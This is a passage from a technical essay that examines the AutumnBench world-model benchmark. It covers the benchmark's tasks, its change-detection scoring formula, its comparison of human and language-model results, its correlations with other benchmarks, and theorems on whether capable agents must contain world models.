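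These figures have little direct bearing on AutumnBench, because its environments have hidden states and far more possible observations. A 16 × 16 grid with two colours can show $2^{256}$ patterns, or about $10^{77}$. An agent can learn such an environment only by assuming that its rules have some simple structure, and not every assumption is enough. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) cites a proof that the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with $H$ even if the value of the best policy is a linear function of known features. Assuming structure in the transition rules is more promising, and the paper proposes an algorithm for environments whose rules are mixtures of known components.

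### When the rules change

In WorldTest's notation, the guarantee covers every $R$ but only one $T$. The agent estimates $T$ from its records of the environment it explored, and its plans are good because that estimate is close to the real $T$. If the examiner changes the rules, this argument no longer applies. Ignoring hard-to-reach states also becomes risky, because the new rules may make those states common.

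Suppose the lamp world also contains a locked box that the agent can't open, with a second button inside. The agent can't learn what that button does by exploring, so if the box is open in the test, it has to guess. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, call this problem the "curse of support shift". They studied agents that explore one environment and must then cope with the worst environment within a certain distance of it. They proved that for some environments, any algorithm's accumulated shortfall grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Efficient learning is possible under extra assumptions, which hold, for example, in their model of stock control, where an agent that enters a failure state gets no further reward.

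Trained agents show a similar weakness. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains without a specific task and must then solve any task in the environment "without any additional training or planning". This is a practical counterpart of Jin and colleagues' theory. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) trained one such agent on records from several grid worlds with doors in different places. The training method averaged the possible futures over all the layouts, so the agent's policies were poor in every layout, including those in the training data. The researchers then gave the agent a short recording from the current environment, and a second network used it to infer that environment's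 rules. The improved agent earned up to twice the reward of the methods they compared it with, and it also did better in layouts absent from the training data. But it had a recording from the new environment, which an agent relying on exploration of the old one would lack.

Altered environments are still useful tests because success in them is strong evidence that an agent has learned a world model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that performs well enough under a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. AutumnBench alters only one rule per environment, which is far less than the proof requires.

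Change detection also avoids the worst part of the problem that Lu and colleagues identified. The agent only has to notice that the old rules no longer hold, not act well under the new ones. Everything that happens before the change could, by definition, have happened in the original environment, so the agent could have encountered it while exploring. If a box that was locked during exploration opened at the start of the test, its opening would be the change the agent has to detect.

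### What URLB's results add

On URLB, Laskin and colleagues compared eight algorithms that differ in the internal reward they generate during exploration. An agent might earn this reward for seeking out situations it predicts badly, visiting varied states, or developing distinct skills. Each algorithm controlled three simulated bodies, with four tasks per body. After exploring and then retraining with a task's reward, the best algorithms reached 40–70% of the performance of an agent trained with that reward for two million steps.

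In 9 of 18 comparisons, performance stayed flat or got worse as the exploration phase grew longer. When agents received exact coordinates instead of images, those that skipped exploration did about as well as most of those that had explored. A respectable URLB score therefore may not reflect anything the agent learned while exploring, which supports WorldTest's choice to leave out retraining.

How the agent stores what it learns may also matter. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) combined several kinds of internal reward with agents that learn a world model. These agents did better on URLB's image-based tasks than agents without a world model. This fits the idea that a model of the environment transfers to a new goal better than habits do, although the score still includes the effect of retraining.

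### How far AutumnBench meets its own requirements

AutumnBench has 129 tasks, one of each type for each of its 43 environments. The tasks differ in how far they depart from the explored environment.

| Task | Rules | What the agent sees | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked prediction | same | a recording with parts hidden | step through it and choose an answer |
| Planning | same | same, plus the target | same, without reset |
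| Change detection | one rule changes partway | same | same, plus reporting the change |

AutumnBench only partly meets the third requirement, that exploration have no goal. According to the October 2025 abstract, models should support "many different tasks unknown ahead of time", but AutumnBench's agents know the type of task before they start. People complete a tutorial for one type and then solve five problems of that type. Language models receive a description of the task at every step of exploration. No reward guides the exploration, but knowing the type of task can still influence it. An agent that expects a planning task can concentrate on the objects it can move, while one that expects a prediction task may focus more on what happens when it does nothing.

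The best defence of describing the test in advance is that agents have to know how to answer. Otherwise, a low score could mean that the agent misunderstood the instructions rather than the environment. The description also leaves out the hidden cells, the altered rule and the target, so the agent cannot prepare a specific answer. But an examiner could explain all three types of test at the start and pick one at random after the agent finishes exploring. The agent would then understand the format without being able to prepare for only one type.

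The fourth requirement is that the test go beyond the explored environment. If this means the test must have different rules, only the 43 change detection tasks meet it. Under the formal definition, adding a reward is enough, so all 129 tasks meet it. An intermediate standard, suggested by environment-level queries, is that the agent should not be able to answer from its own trajectories alone.

By that standard, planning is the weakest of the three. According to the prompt, the test uses "the same environment" the model explored. In the 26 environments without randomness, an agent that happened to reach the target arrangement while exploring could repeat the same keypresses, provided the test starts from the same initial state. Language models could copy the keypresses from their full history, which they can still see. Some targets are also easy to reach by accident. Warrier and colleagues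 tested a random agent, which reached the goal within 1,000 steps 40% of the time on average, and every time in nine of the environments.

One argument for the planning test is that the agent doesn't know the target while it explores, so it cannot practise for it. In most cases it has to combine what it learned about separate actions into a sequence it has never tried. Because the reset button is removed, a mistake can be permanent, which penalises trial and error. The theory of reward-free exploration also gives some support, since an agent prepared for every possible target must know the rules thoroughly. However, Jin and colleagues proved their lower bound on exploration for agents that must succeed for every reward. They left open whether an agent needs less exploration when a single reward is fixed in advance but hidden, which is relevant because AutumnBench sets one target per environment.

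Masked prediction has a stronger defence, although it too uses the original rules. The examiner chooses the actions in the recording and can include ones the agent neglected. In the environment where Claude 4 Sonnet misread a cell that moves on its own, it had also concluded that clicking did nothing. The recording then showed several clicks inside the hidden region, and additional blue cells later appeared outside it. An agent had to know what clicking does to choose the right picture, and Claude's own trajectory did not contain the answer. As with the lamp, the risk is that the visible part of a recording teaches the agent a rule it should already have known.

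Change detection comes closest to what the requirement seems to ask for, but the agent knows from the prompt that the environment starts out normal and that one rule will change. It only has to find out when the rule changes. The warning is defensible, because an agent that did not know to look for a change might notice one and not report it.

Tests that alter the rules may measure a different ability. Warrier and colleagues compared six models' scores on AutumnBench with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The models' SWE-bench ranking was nearly identical to their ranking on masked prediction (a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means the same order) and similar to their ranking on planning (0.90), but only weakly related to their ranking on change detection (0.26). They suggest that change detection relies on reasoning about how rules have changed,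 which other benchmarks do not test directly. With only six models, all scoring between 8% and 22% on change detection, chance could account for much of the difference.

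## How AutumnBench scores answers, and what it found

AutumnBench scores each of its 129 problems between 0 and 1, and an agent's overall result is roughly the average of these scores. The 86 prediction and planning problems are scored either 0 or 1, while the 43 change detection problems also give partial credit for a late answer.

### The grid worlds

The 43 environments are programs in Autumn, a small language for describing cause and effect on two-dimensional grids. An Autumn program first sets the grid's size and background colour. It then defines the types of object, with their shapes, colours and internal variables. It also gives each object a starting state and a default behaviour for steps in which the agent does nothing. The remaining rules, called event handlers, each make a change when a condition is met. For example, a handler might move an object up whenever the agent presses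 the up key.

Warrier and colleagues give the example of a treasure hunt on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent moves a grey probe with the arrow keys, and a blue bar along the top shows roughly how far the probe is from the nearest treasure, with a random error at each step. Undiscovered treasures are black on a black background, and clicking one turns it gold. In POMDP terms, the positions of undiscovered treasures are part of the hidden state. The agent observes only the colour of each cell, and where two objects overlap, it sees the colour of the one on top.

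Half of the programs have 23 lines or fewer, and the full range is 5 to 141 lines. Grids range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25, and 16 × 16 is the most common size. Each environment has one to five types of object and up to eight hidden variables. Some environments imitate physical processes such as plant growth, and others borrow from Atari games or from Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from heaps. A few contain other agents with goals of their own, or tools whose use the player has to work out.

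Because the worlds are programs, the designers can create a test by editing the code. For a change detection problem, they change one event handler so that it behaves differently once a condition is met. Warrier and colleagues keep some problems private to stop the answers from leaking.

### Marking a prediction or a plan

In the prediction task, the agent steps through a recording whose later frames have part of the grid masked. People use a slider, and language models use commands to go forward and back. The agent then chooses among six pictures of the masked region in the final frame. The correct picture earns 1 and any other earns 0, so random guessing averages 16.7%. Because a recording of a partly random environment could have turned out in several ways, the designers write the six options so that exactly one matches whichever outcome occurs.

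Answers chosen from six options are easy to mark, but choosing one is much easier than filling in the masked cells. A masked region of 8 × 8 cells in two colours has $2^{64}$ possible patterns, and the agent has to rule out only five. It could sometimes do this with a partial understanding of the rules, for example by knowing roughly how many blue cells there should be.

In the planning task, people see the target arrangement next to the live grid, with the irrelevant cells shaded out. Language models receive the target as rows of colour names, together with a grid of ones and zeros that marks which cells count. The program compares the grid with the target after every step. The agent scores 1 if the marked cells match, however many steps it took, and 0 if it quits or never reaches the target. There is no partial credit, so an agent that gets all but one of the marked cells right still scores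 0.

### Marking the report of a change

In the change detection task, the agent acts in the altered environment until it thinks a rule has changed, and says so. It then picks the frame in which the change first appeared, and can look back through the frames it has seen to do so.

As in the lamp example, the correct answer is the first step at which the observations become impossible under the old rules. If $o'_{0:t}$ stands for everything the agent has observed up to step $t$, and $a_{1:t}$ for its actions, the change time is

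$$t^* = \min\{t \ge 1 : P_M(o'_{0:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ P_M(o'_{0:t-1} \mid a_{1:t-1}) > 0\}.$$

$P_M$ is the probability under the rules of the original environment $M$. If the agent answers $t$, its score is

$$\text{score}(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t < t^* - 1 \\ 1 & \text{if } t = t^* - 1 \text{ or } t = t^* \\ \dfrac{1.377}{1 - \frac{t}{t^*}\,e^{-t/t^*}} - 1.178 & \text{if } t > t^*. \end{cases}$$

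At the change time, the formula in the last line also gives 1.00, so the score falls smoothly as the answer gets later. At twice the change time, $2e^{-2}$ is about 0.271, and the score is 1.377 / 0.729 − 1.178, or about 0.71. For a very late answer, the exponential term is close to zero, and the score approaches 1.377 − 1.178, or about 0.20. The table gives the scores for a change at step 10.

| Answer | Score |
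|---|---|
| Step 8 or earlier | 0 |
| Step 9 or 10 | 1.00 |
| Step 15 | 0.89 |
| Step 20 | 0.71 |
| Step 30 | 0.44 |
| Step 50 | 0.25 |
| Step 100 | 0.20 |

Because the formula depends on the ratio of $t$ to $t^*$, the same delay lowers the score more when the change comes early. An answer five steps late scores 0.71 if the change came at step 5, but 0.99 if it came at step 50. The condition that triggers a change can depend on what the agent does, so an agent that put off the relevant action would lose less for the same delay.

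Because of the 0.20 floor, an agent can also score points without noticing anything. It could press keys at random for 1,000 steps and then report the last step as the change. Warrier and colleagues' random agent set off the change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time on average, so this strategy would score at least 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%.

An agent scores zero only if it reports a change too early, never triggers the change, or gives no answer. A late report always scores above zero. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 9.5% on this task, which is possible only if it scored zero in more than half of the environments. Late reports therefore cannot be its main problem.

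### How people became a single score

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. None was colour-blind, and all passed checks that they were paying attention and understood the task. Each problem received 20 attempts, for a total of 2,580, or about five per person.

The "human" score for a problem is the 80th percentile of its 20 attempts rather than their average. Warrier and colleagues argue that differences between online participants often reflect effort more than ability, and they wanted the score to represent an average person who takes the task seriously. But this method discards failures by people who tried as well as by people who were careless. When every attempt earns 0 or 1, five successes out of 20 give a human score of 1, even though three-quarters of the attempts failed.

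This rule raises the score even for random guessing. If 20 people guessed at random on a prediction problem, there would be about a 23% chance that at least five were right, compared with a 16.7% chance for a single guesser. The published human scores must also involve some further smoothing or averaging, because several of the prediction scores lie between 0 and 1, such as 0.38 and 0.52, and a plain percentile of 20 zeros and ones would not produce these values.

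By this measure, people scored 90.2% overall. Each language model had only one attempt per problem because of cost. A model that made 20 attempts and kept its 80th-percentile score would probably do better than it did in a single run, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between the models and a typical person. How much it exaggerates the gap depends on how often people failed.

### Scores by task

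Warrier and colleagues had tested the first five models in the table by October 2025. In early 2026 they added Claude Opus 4.6, with the same prompts and one attempt per problem, to check whether AutumnBench was still hard for newer models. They give an exact human score only for the whole benchmark, but people scored higher than the first five models on all three tasks.

| Agent | Tested | Prediction | Planning | Change detection | Overall |
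|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 19.5% | 20.9% | 7.7% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 25.6% | 20.9% | 11.6% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 25.6% | 14.0% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2025 | 30.2% | 34.9% | 9.5% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 2025 | 27.9% | 32.6% | 22.2% | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | 44.2% | 55.8% | 19.8% | 39.9% |
| People (80th percentile) | 2025 | – | – | – | 90.2% |

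Several of the prediction scores are close to chance. A random guesser would get about seven of the 43 problems right on average. Qwen got about eight right, the two Gemini models 11 each, o3 12, Claude 4 Sonnet 13 and Claude Opus 4.6 19. A guesser would get 11 or more right about 9% of the time, and 13 or more about 2% of the time. The results of Qwen and the Gemini models are therefore compatible with guessing. Claude 4 Sonnet's score, and perhaps o3's, probably reflects some useful information about the environments, but only Opus 4.6 scored far enough above chance to leave little doubt.

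The change detection scores were weaker still. Qwen, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the 16% that an agent could get by pressing keys at random and reporting the last step. The other three models scored only slightly above it. Chance performance is harder to define for planning because it depends on how long an agent keeps trying, but the random agent succeeded 40% of the time within 1,000 steps, a higher score than every model except Opus 4.6.

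Averaged over the three tasks, people beat all three models in the original October 2025 comparison (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) in every environment. Some problems were hard for people too. In one environment, the human score was 0.33 on a planning problem that o3 solved, and in another it was 0.15 on change detection.

The same three models did better in random environments than in deterministic ones, while people did equally well in both. This seems surprising, since randomness should make rules harder to infer. One possible reason is that the 17 random environments tend to have shorter programs, with a median of 18 lines versus 24 for the others. Another is that a change in a random environment has to produce something that was previously impossible, which may make the change easier to notice.

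### Why the models lost points

Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap between people and models to differences in exploration and in belief updating (revising a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it). They say the models often noticed during the test that an observation contradicted a rule they had inferred, but still used that rule to answer.

Claude 4 Sonnet's notes on the environment with a moving blue cell show something similar. The test recording contradicted Claude's earlier conclusions about both the arrow keys and clicks, and Claude immediately noted the contradiction about movement. Yet it chose the picture with blue cells at the places where someone had clicked, although one of those clicks came 17 steps before the final frame, and it scored 0 on the problem. Claude partly revised its beliefs, since it now connected clicks with blue cells, but it did not combine this with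 what it had just learned about how the cells move.

One set of notes cannot show how common such mistakes are, but it does show why the two explanations are hard to separate. If Claude had waited a few steps while exploring, it would have had less to revise during the test.

Lack of memory is a less likely explanation for most of the low scores. Each language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. By the end of the test, the full history of actions and observations took up an average of 1.3% of Claude 4 Sonnet's limit and 23.3% of o3's. For Qwen, it reached 96.7% in at least one run but averaged 22.0%.

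### Whether spending more helps

Warrier and colleagues also asked whether models that cost more to run did better. They worked out each model's cost per problem and sorted the environments according to whether scores rose with cost. Scores rose in 25 of the 43 environments, and stayed flat or fell in the other 18. For single tasks, they rose less often:

| Task | Environments where scores rose with cost (of 43) |
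|---|---|
| Prediction | 16 |
| Planning | 16 |
| Change detection | 14 |

Warrier and colleagues conclude that the models have fundamental limitations in reasoning that extra resources alone cannot overcome. The evidence for this is weak because they compared different models, mostly from different companies, and the more expensive ones differ from the cheaper ones in training as well as in how much computation they use. A better test would run one model several times with different limits on how long it can reason.

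The method for sorting environments is also fragile. Warrier and colleagues say that in the first group of environments, performance "strictly increases" with cost. But each model gets a single score of 0 or 1 on a prediction or planning problem, and such scores cannot keep rising across five models. They must therefore have used a looser test for individual tasks, such as an upward trend. Even if cost made no difference, some environments would show an upward trend by chance. If each had a 50% chance of showing one, 25 or more of the 43 would do so about 18% of the time.

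The environments where spending more did not help tended to be either very easy or very hard. When every model solves a problem, or none does, the scores cannot show any effect of spending, which is a simpler explanation than a fundamental limit. One of the hardest environments has eight hidden variables, more than any other, and none of the 2025 models scored a point in its prediction task.

Longer exploration did not help much either. After adjusting for environment difficulty, Warrier and colleagues found no relation between score and run length for o3 (correlation 0.01) and only a weak one for Qwen (0.20). The Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro runs varied too little in length for a useful test.

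### Agreement with other benchmarks

If AutumnBench measures a general ability to learn how environments work, models that do well on it should also do well on other tasks that need this ability. Warrier and colleagues checked this by comparing the models' overall scores with their results on four other benchmarks, which they took from public leaderboards on 25 March 2026. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

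$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

All six models have scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software faults. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first and Qwen last in both rankings. Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 swap places, as do the two Gemini models, so four models differ by one position and the squared differences add up to 4. The rank correlation is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. Only 12 of the 720 possible rankings of six models agree at least this closely with a given ranking, so a random ranking would do so about once in 60 tries.

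The other three correlations are weaker, and two of them use fewer models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Models | Correlation with overall score | Chance of a correlation at least this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software faults | 6 | 0.89 | 1 in 60 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 5 | 0.70 | about 1 in 9 |
| TerminalBench | tasks on a computer's command line | 3 | 0.50 | 1 in 2 |
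| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 6 | 0.26 | about 1 in 3 |

The correlations with TerminalBench mean very little because they are based on only three models. Warrier and colleagues report a correlation of 1.00 between TerminalBench and the planning task, but three models can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in six. The correlation with change detection is −0.50. Warrier and colleagues advise caution about samples this small.

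The SWE-bench result fits their suggestion that learning how an environment works also helps with real software, since a programmer has to find out how an unfamiliar system behaves. It also fits a simpler explanation, that some models are better at most things. Opus 4.6, the newest of the six, came first on every benchmark in the table. GPQA Diamond has the second-highest correlation even though it consists of written questions, with nothing to explore. The weak correlation for AIME is some evidence against a single general ability, but six models are too few to make it strong evidence. A better test would compare many models of similar general ability to see whether AutumnBench predicts which of them do better in unfamiliar software.

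### Newer models

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.9% overall, well above the previous best, o3's 27.5%, but it improved on only two of the three tasks. It solved 24 planning problems, compared with 15 for the best earlier model, and 19 prediction problems, compared with 13. In this one set of runs, it did not improve on change detection, the task of noticing a changed rule, where it scored 19.8%, slightly less than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Opus 4.6 was the first model to score in two environments where every earlier model had failed all three tasks. In 12 other environments, no model scored on any task.

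Opus 4.6 is the latest model with a score in the ICML paper, so the gap of about 50 percentage points between models and people dates from early 2026. Results on ARC-AGI-3, another interactive benchmark, suggest that the gap may have narrowed since. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), that model had reached 30.2% by 24 July, the highest score at the time, and completed five public games that no model had beaten before. Later models have scored much higher. ARC-AGI-3 sets a goal in every game and penalises extra actions, so its scores cannot be converted into AutumnBench scores. They show that models have quickly become better at working out the rules of unfamiliar grid worlds by acting in them. Only new AutumnBench runs could show whether models have also become better at detecting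 a change in those rules.

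## The case for judging outputs

AutumnBench can give people and language models the same problems and mark them by the same rules because its scores ignore what goes on inside them. The argument for scoring agents this way has four premises:

1. People, language models and symbolic programs do not store knowledge in a common format.
2. Outside examiners often cannot look inside a system, because the company that made it keeps its weights (the numbers a network learns in training) private.
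3. A test that requires knowledge in a particular format also measures skill in using that format.
4. A world model matters because of what it lets the agent do.

An examiner who accepts all four, and who wants to compare different kinds of agent, should score what the agents do.

The lack of a common format is hard to dispute. A person's knowledge of the lamp is in their brain, a language model's is spread across billions of weights, and a symbolic program might hold the same rule in one line of code. This is why Warrier and colleagues object to required formats. In the October 2025 version of their paper, they add that such formats need a "white-box" model, one whose workings the examiner can see. That is true of tests that read a network's internal activations, but not of tests that ask for a written program or a causal graph, which a closed model or a person could supply.

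Private weights prevent outsiders from examining a model, but its developer still can, and anyone can examine a model whose weights are public. Private weights are therefore a stronger reason to judge outputs in a public benchmark than in a developer's internal tests.

A cook who knows a kitchen well could fail a test that asks for its transition function, only for lack of skill with the format. Behavioural tests reduce this problem but do not remove it. In AutumnBench, a language model has to read the grid from rows of colour names, and a model that misreads them may score badly even if it has worked out the rules.

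The fourth premise is the most important. If two agents would act alike in every situation that could arise, how each one stores its knowledge makes no practical difference. But a test covers only a few situations, and the examiner has to infer how the agent would act in the others. The argument therefore depends on whether success at a limited set of tasks can show that an agent has learned the rules of its environment.

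### When success requires a world model

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that it can, under strict conditions. The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, and its rules must be Markov and stay the same over time. The agent must see the full state, and every state must be reachable from every other.

The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, meaning it chooses each action based on a goal and everything that has happened so far. In the theorem, it never chooses at random. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of simple goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, $n$, is the number of simple goals in the longest sequence.

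For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is its maximum failure rate. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ succeeds at least half as often as an ideal agent.

Under these conditions, an examiner can work out the environment's transition probabilities just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does first. Suppose the lamp is faulty and lights after 70% of presses. The examiner gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can take one action to bet that the lamp will light at most $k$ times in the next 10 presses, or another to bet on more than $k$. The agent can't influence whether a press lights the lamp, so its only real decision is which bet to make.

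| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ | Chance of more than $k$ | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most 8 |

As the examiner raises $k$, an ideal agent switches bets at 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ may make the worse bet if its chance of winning is at least half that of the better one. This holds at $k = 6$ and $k = 7$ but not at 5 or 8, so the agent must switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

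More presses give a more accurate estimate. If $p$ is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, and $\hat p$ is the examiner's estimate of it, the theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

Each press adds two simple goals to the sequence (press the button, get a certain result), and the opening bet adds one, so 10 presses give a depth of 21. The table shows the largest possible error for the faulty lamp.

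| Presses | Goal depth | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Even an agent with a high failure rate must therefore have an accurate model built into its policy, provided it keeps to that rate on long enough goals. The model's error is zero if an outcome is certain or impossible. For rare outcomes, the error can be large relative to their probability, so an imperfect agent may never have learned about them.

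The length of the goals matters because an agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need these probabilities. To choose between two buttons, it needs to know which is more likely to light the lamp, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues proved that an examiner can learn nothing about the size of any transition probability from even perfect performance on one-step goals.

They also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents that had learned from 500 random steps, the estimates had an average error of 0.171 at a goal depth of 10. For agents that had learned from 10,000 steps, the error was 0.066 at that depth and 0.031 at a depth of 600. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem gave no guarantee. But these agents planned with an explicit model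 learned from the data. The experiment shows that an examiner can recover such a model from an agent's choices alone, but not that agents built without a model acquire one.

### What the theorem supports

The theorem gives a stronger reason than convenience for judging agents by their outputs. If an agent does well enough on enough of these goals, its policy contains the rules of the environment, however the agent is built. Richens and colleagues point out that the method works even when the company keeps the weights private.

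They also note that the result doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan, or settle what the agent knows in any deeper sense. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly notes that the earlier theorem that robust agents learn causal models leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. Failure is also hard to interpret, because an agent may have learned the rules and still plan badly.

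The examiner also has to know what the agent is trying to do. *Math for AI safety* explains that the same behaviour is compatible with many combinations of model and goal. An agent that never presses the lamp's button may think the button is broken, or it may prefer the dark. WorldTest avoids much of this ambiguity by setting an explicit objective in the test phase, although the agent still has to pursue it.

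### Why three tasks are not enough

AutumnBench has three tasks per environment, far fewer than the theorem requires. Even the small environment in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, and the examiner needs a separate series of bets for each. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that a policy optimal for a single reward doesn't contain full information about its environment.

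The three tasks also do not jointly test one model of the environment. Each AutumnBench problem has its own interaction phase, so an agent that solves all three tasks may have explored the environment separately for each. Each human participant saw only one type of task. Many of the environments also break the theorem's assumptions. In Nim, for example, a player can't put back removed objects, so some states can't be reached without a reset.

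Three successes are still evidence, because an agent would both guess the right picture (one chance in six) and reach the planning target by random play (40% on average) only about 7% of the time, if the two were independent. Repeated success across 43 environments would be very unlikely to come from luck, but it would not show which rules the agent had learned in any one of them.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and to environments they can only partly see. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would succeed at least half as often as an ideal agent while revealing nothing. The paper also shows that, for agents that don't choose at random, simpler goals with only two alternative sequences are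 enough, and the error shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

But the goals in this proof refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Even an agent that saw nothing could do as well as possible by placing the right bet and then moving at random until it had pressed the button often enough. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent can see, as AutumnBench's planning targets do, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying rules.

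*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes good average performance over a range of tasks instead of a minimum on every goal. When part of the state is hidden, an agent that performs this well needs memory that works like a belief about the hidden state, such as a cook's estimate of whether a pot is boiling. Averages are closer to what benchmarks report, but the result still assumes a broad range of tasks in the environment.

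A few goals can be enough to recover transition rules if the examiner sees more than the agent's actions. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) recovered these rules from agents' Q-values, the agents' estimates of the future reward each action will bring. In a maze, one goal can leave the rules unclear, since an action's value shows how close it brings the agent to the goal but not which of several equally close squares it leads to. Adding a second goal elsewhere can distinguish those squares.

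Letcher and colleagues recovered the rules of a simple environment of four connected rooms almost perfectly. They used one goal when nothing was random, four when wind sometimes blew the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. They also recovered an accurate model for a simulated robot arm from four goals. These agents had no explicit model, so the result supplies some of what the experiment by Richens and colleagues lacked. However, the examiner has to read the Q-values from inside the agent, so the method isn't purely behavioural.

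### Looking further than the next step

Examiners can also learn more from outputs by asking better questions. A common test for a model trained on sequences, such as game transcripts, is whether the next move it predicts is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading this test can be, using a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move unless that column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, it would predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

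Their alternative uses a classic result about systems with finitely many states and no randomness, the Myhill–Nerode theorem. For any two states that really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one and not from the other. That sequence may be long, so a test that looks one move ahead can miss it. Vafa and colleagues propose two checks:

- **Compression:** if two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
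- **Distinction:** if they lead to different states, the model should allow different continuations. Precision is the share of the differences it finds that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that it finds.

They applied the checks to models trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route was a list of compass directions between a starting point and a destination. One model learned from shortest paths and another from "noisy" shortest paths, with distances varied to imitate traffic. A third learned from random walks.

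| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first model found the shortest possible route for 97% of new pairs of places. But when two routes reached the same intersection with the same destination ahead, it usually failed to recognise that the same onward routes were available. Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the random-walk model's routes. It included streets with physically impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional slips do not explain this, because when they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

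They then forced detours by replacing some of the models' turns with other legal turns picked at random. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

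The shortest-path training routes averaged about 40 steps, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of routes would include one. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make this model fail.

The random-walk model did much better, perhaps because its training routes covered many places that no efficient driver would visit. It was also trained on 91 million routes, far more than the 31 million noisy ones and 2.9 million shortest ones used for the other models. It failed the compression check half the time but coped even when half its turns were detours, so a low compression score doesn't always mean that a model will fail in practice.

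Both checks use only a model's outputs, but the examiner needs to know the true state after every sequence and the probability the model assigns to each next step. A simpler version might work for AutumnBench, in which the examiner brings an agent to the same state by two different routes, asks the same question each time, and compares the answers.

### From orbits to forces

We can also test what a model has learned by giving it a new task that depends on the same rules. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million sequences of planets orbiting suns, simulated with Newton's laws. The model predicted the planets' positions in new solar systems almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

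The researchers then gave it a little further training on a different task, predicting the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

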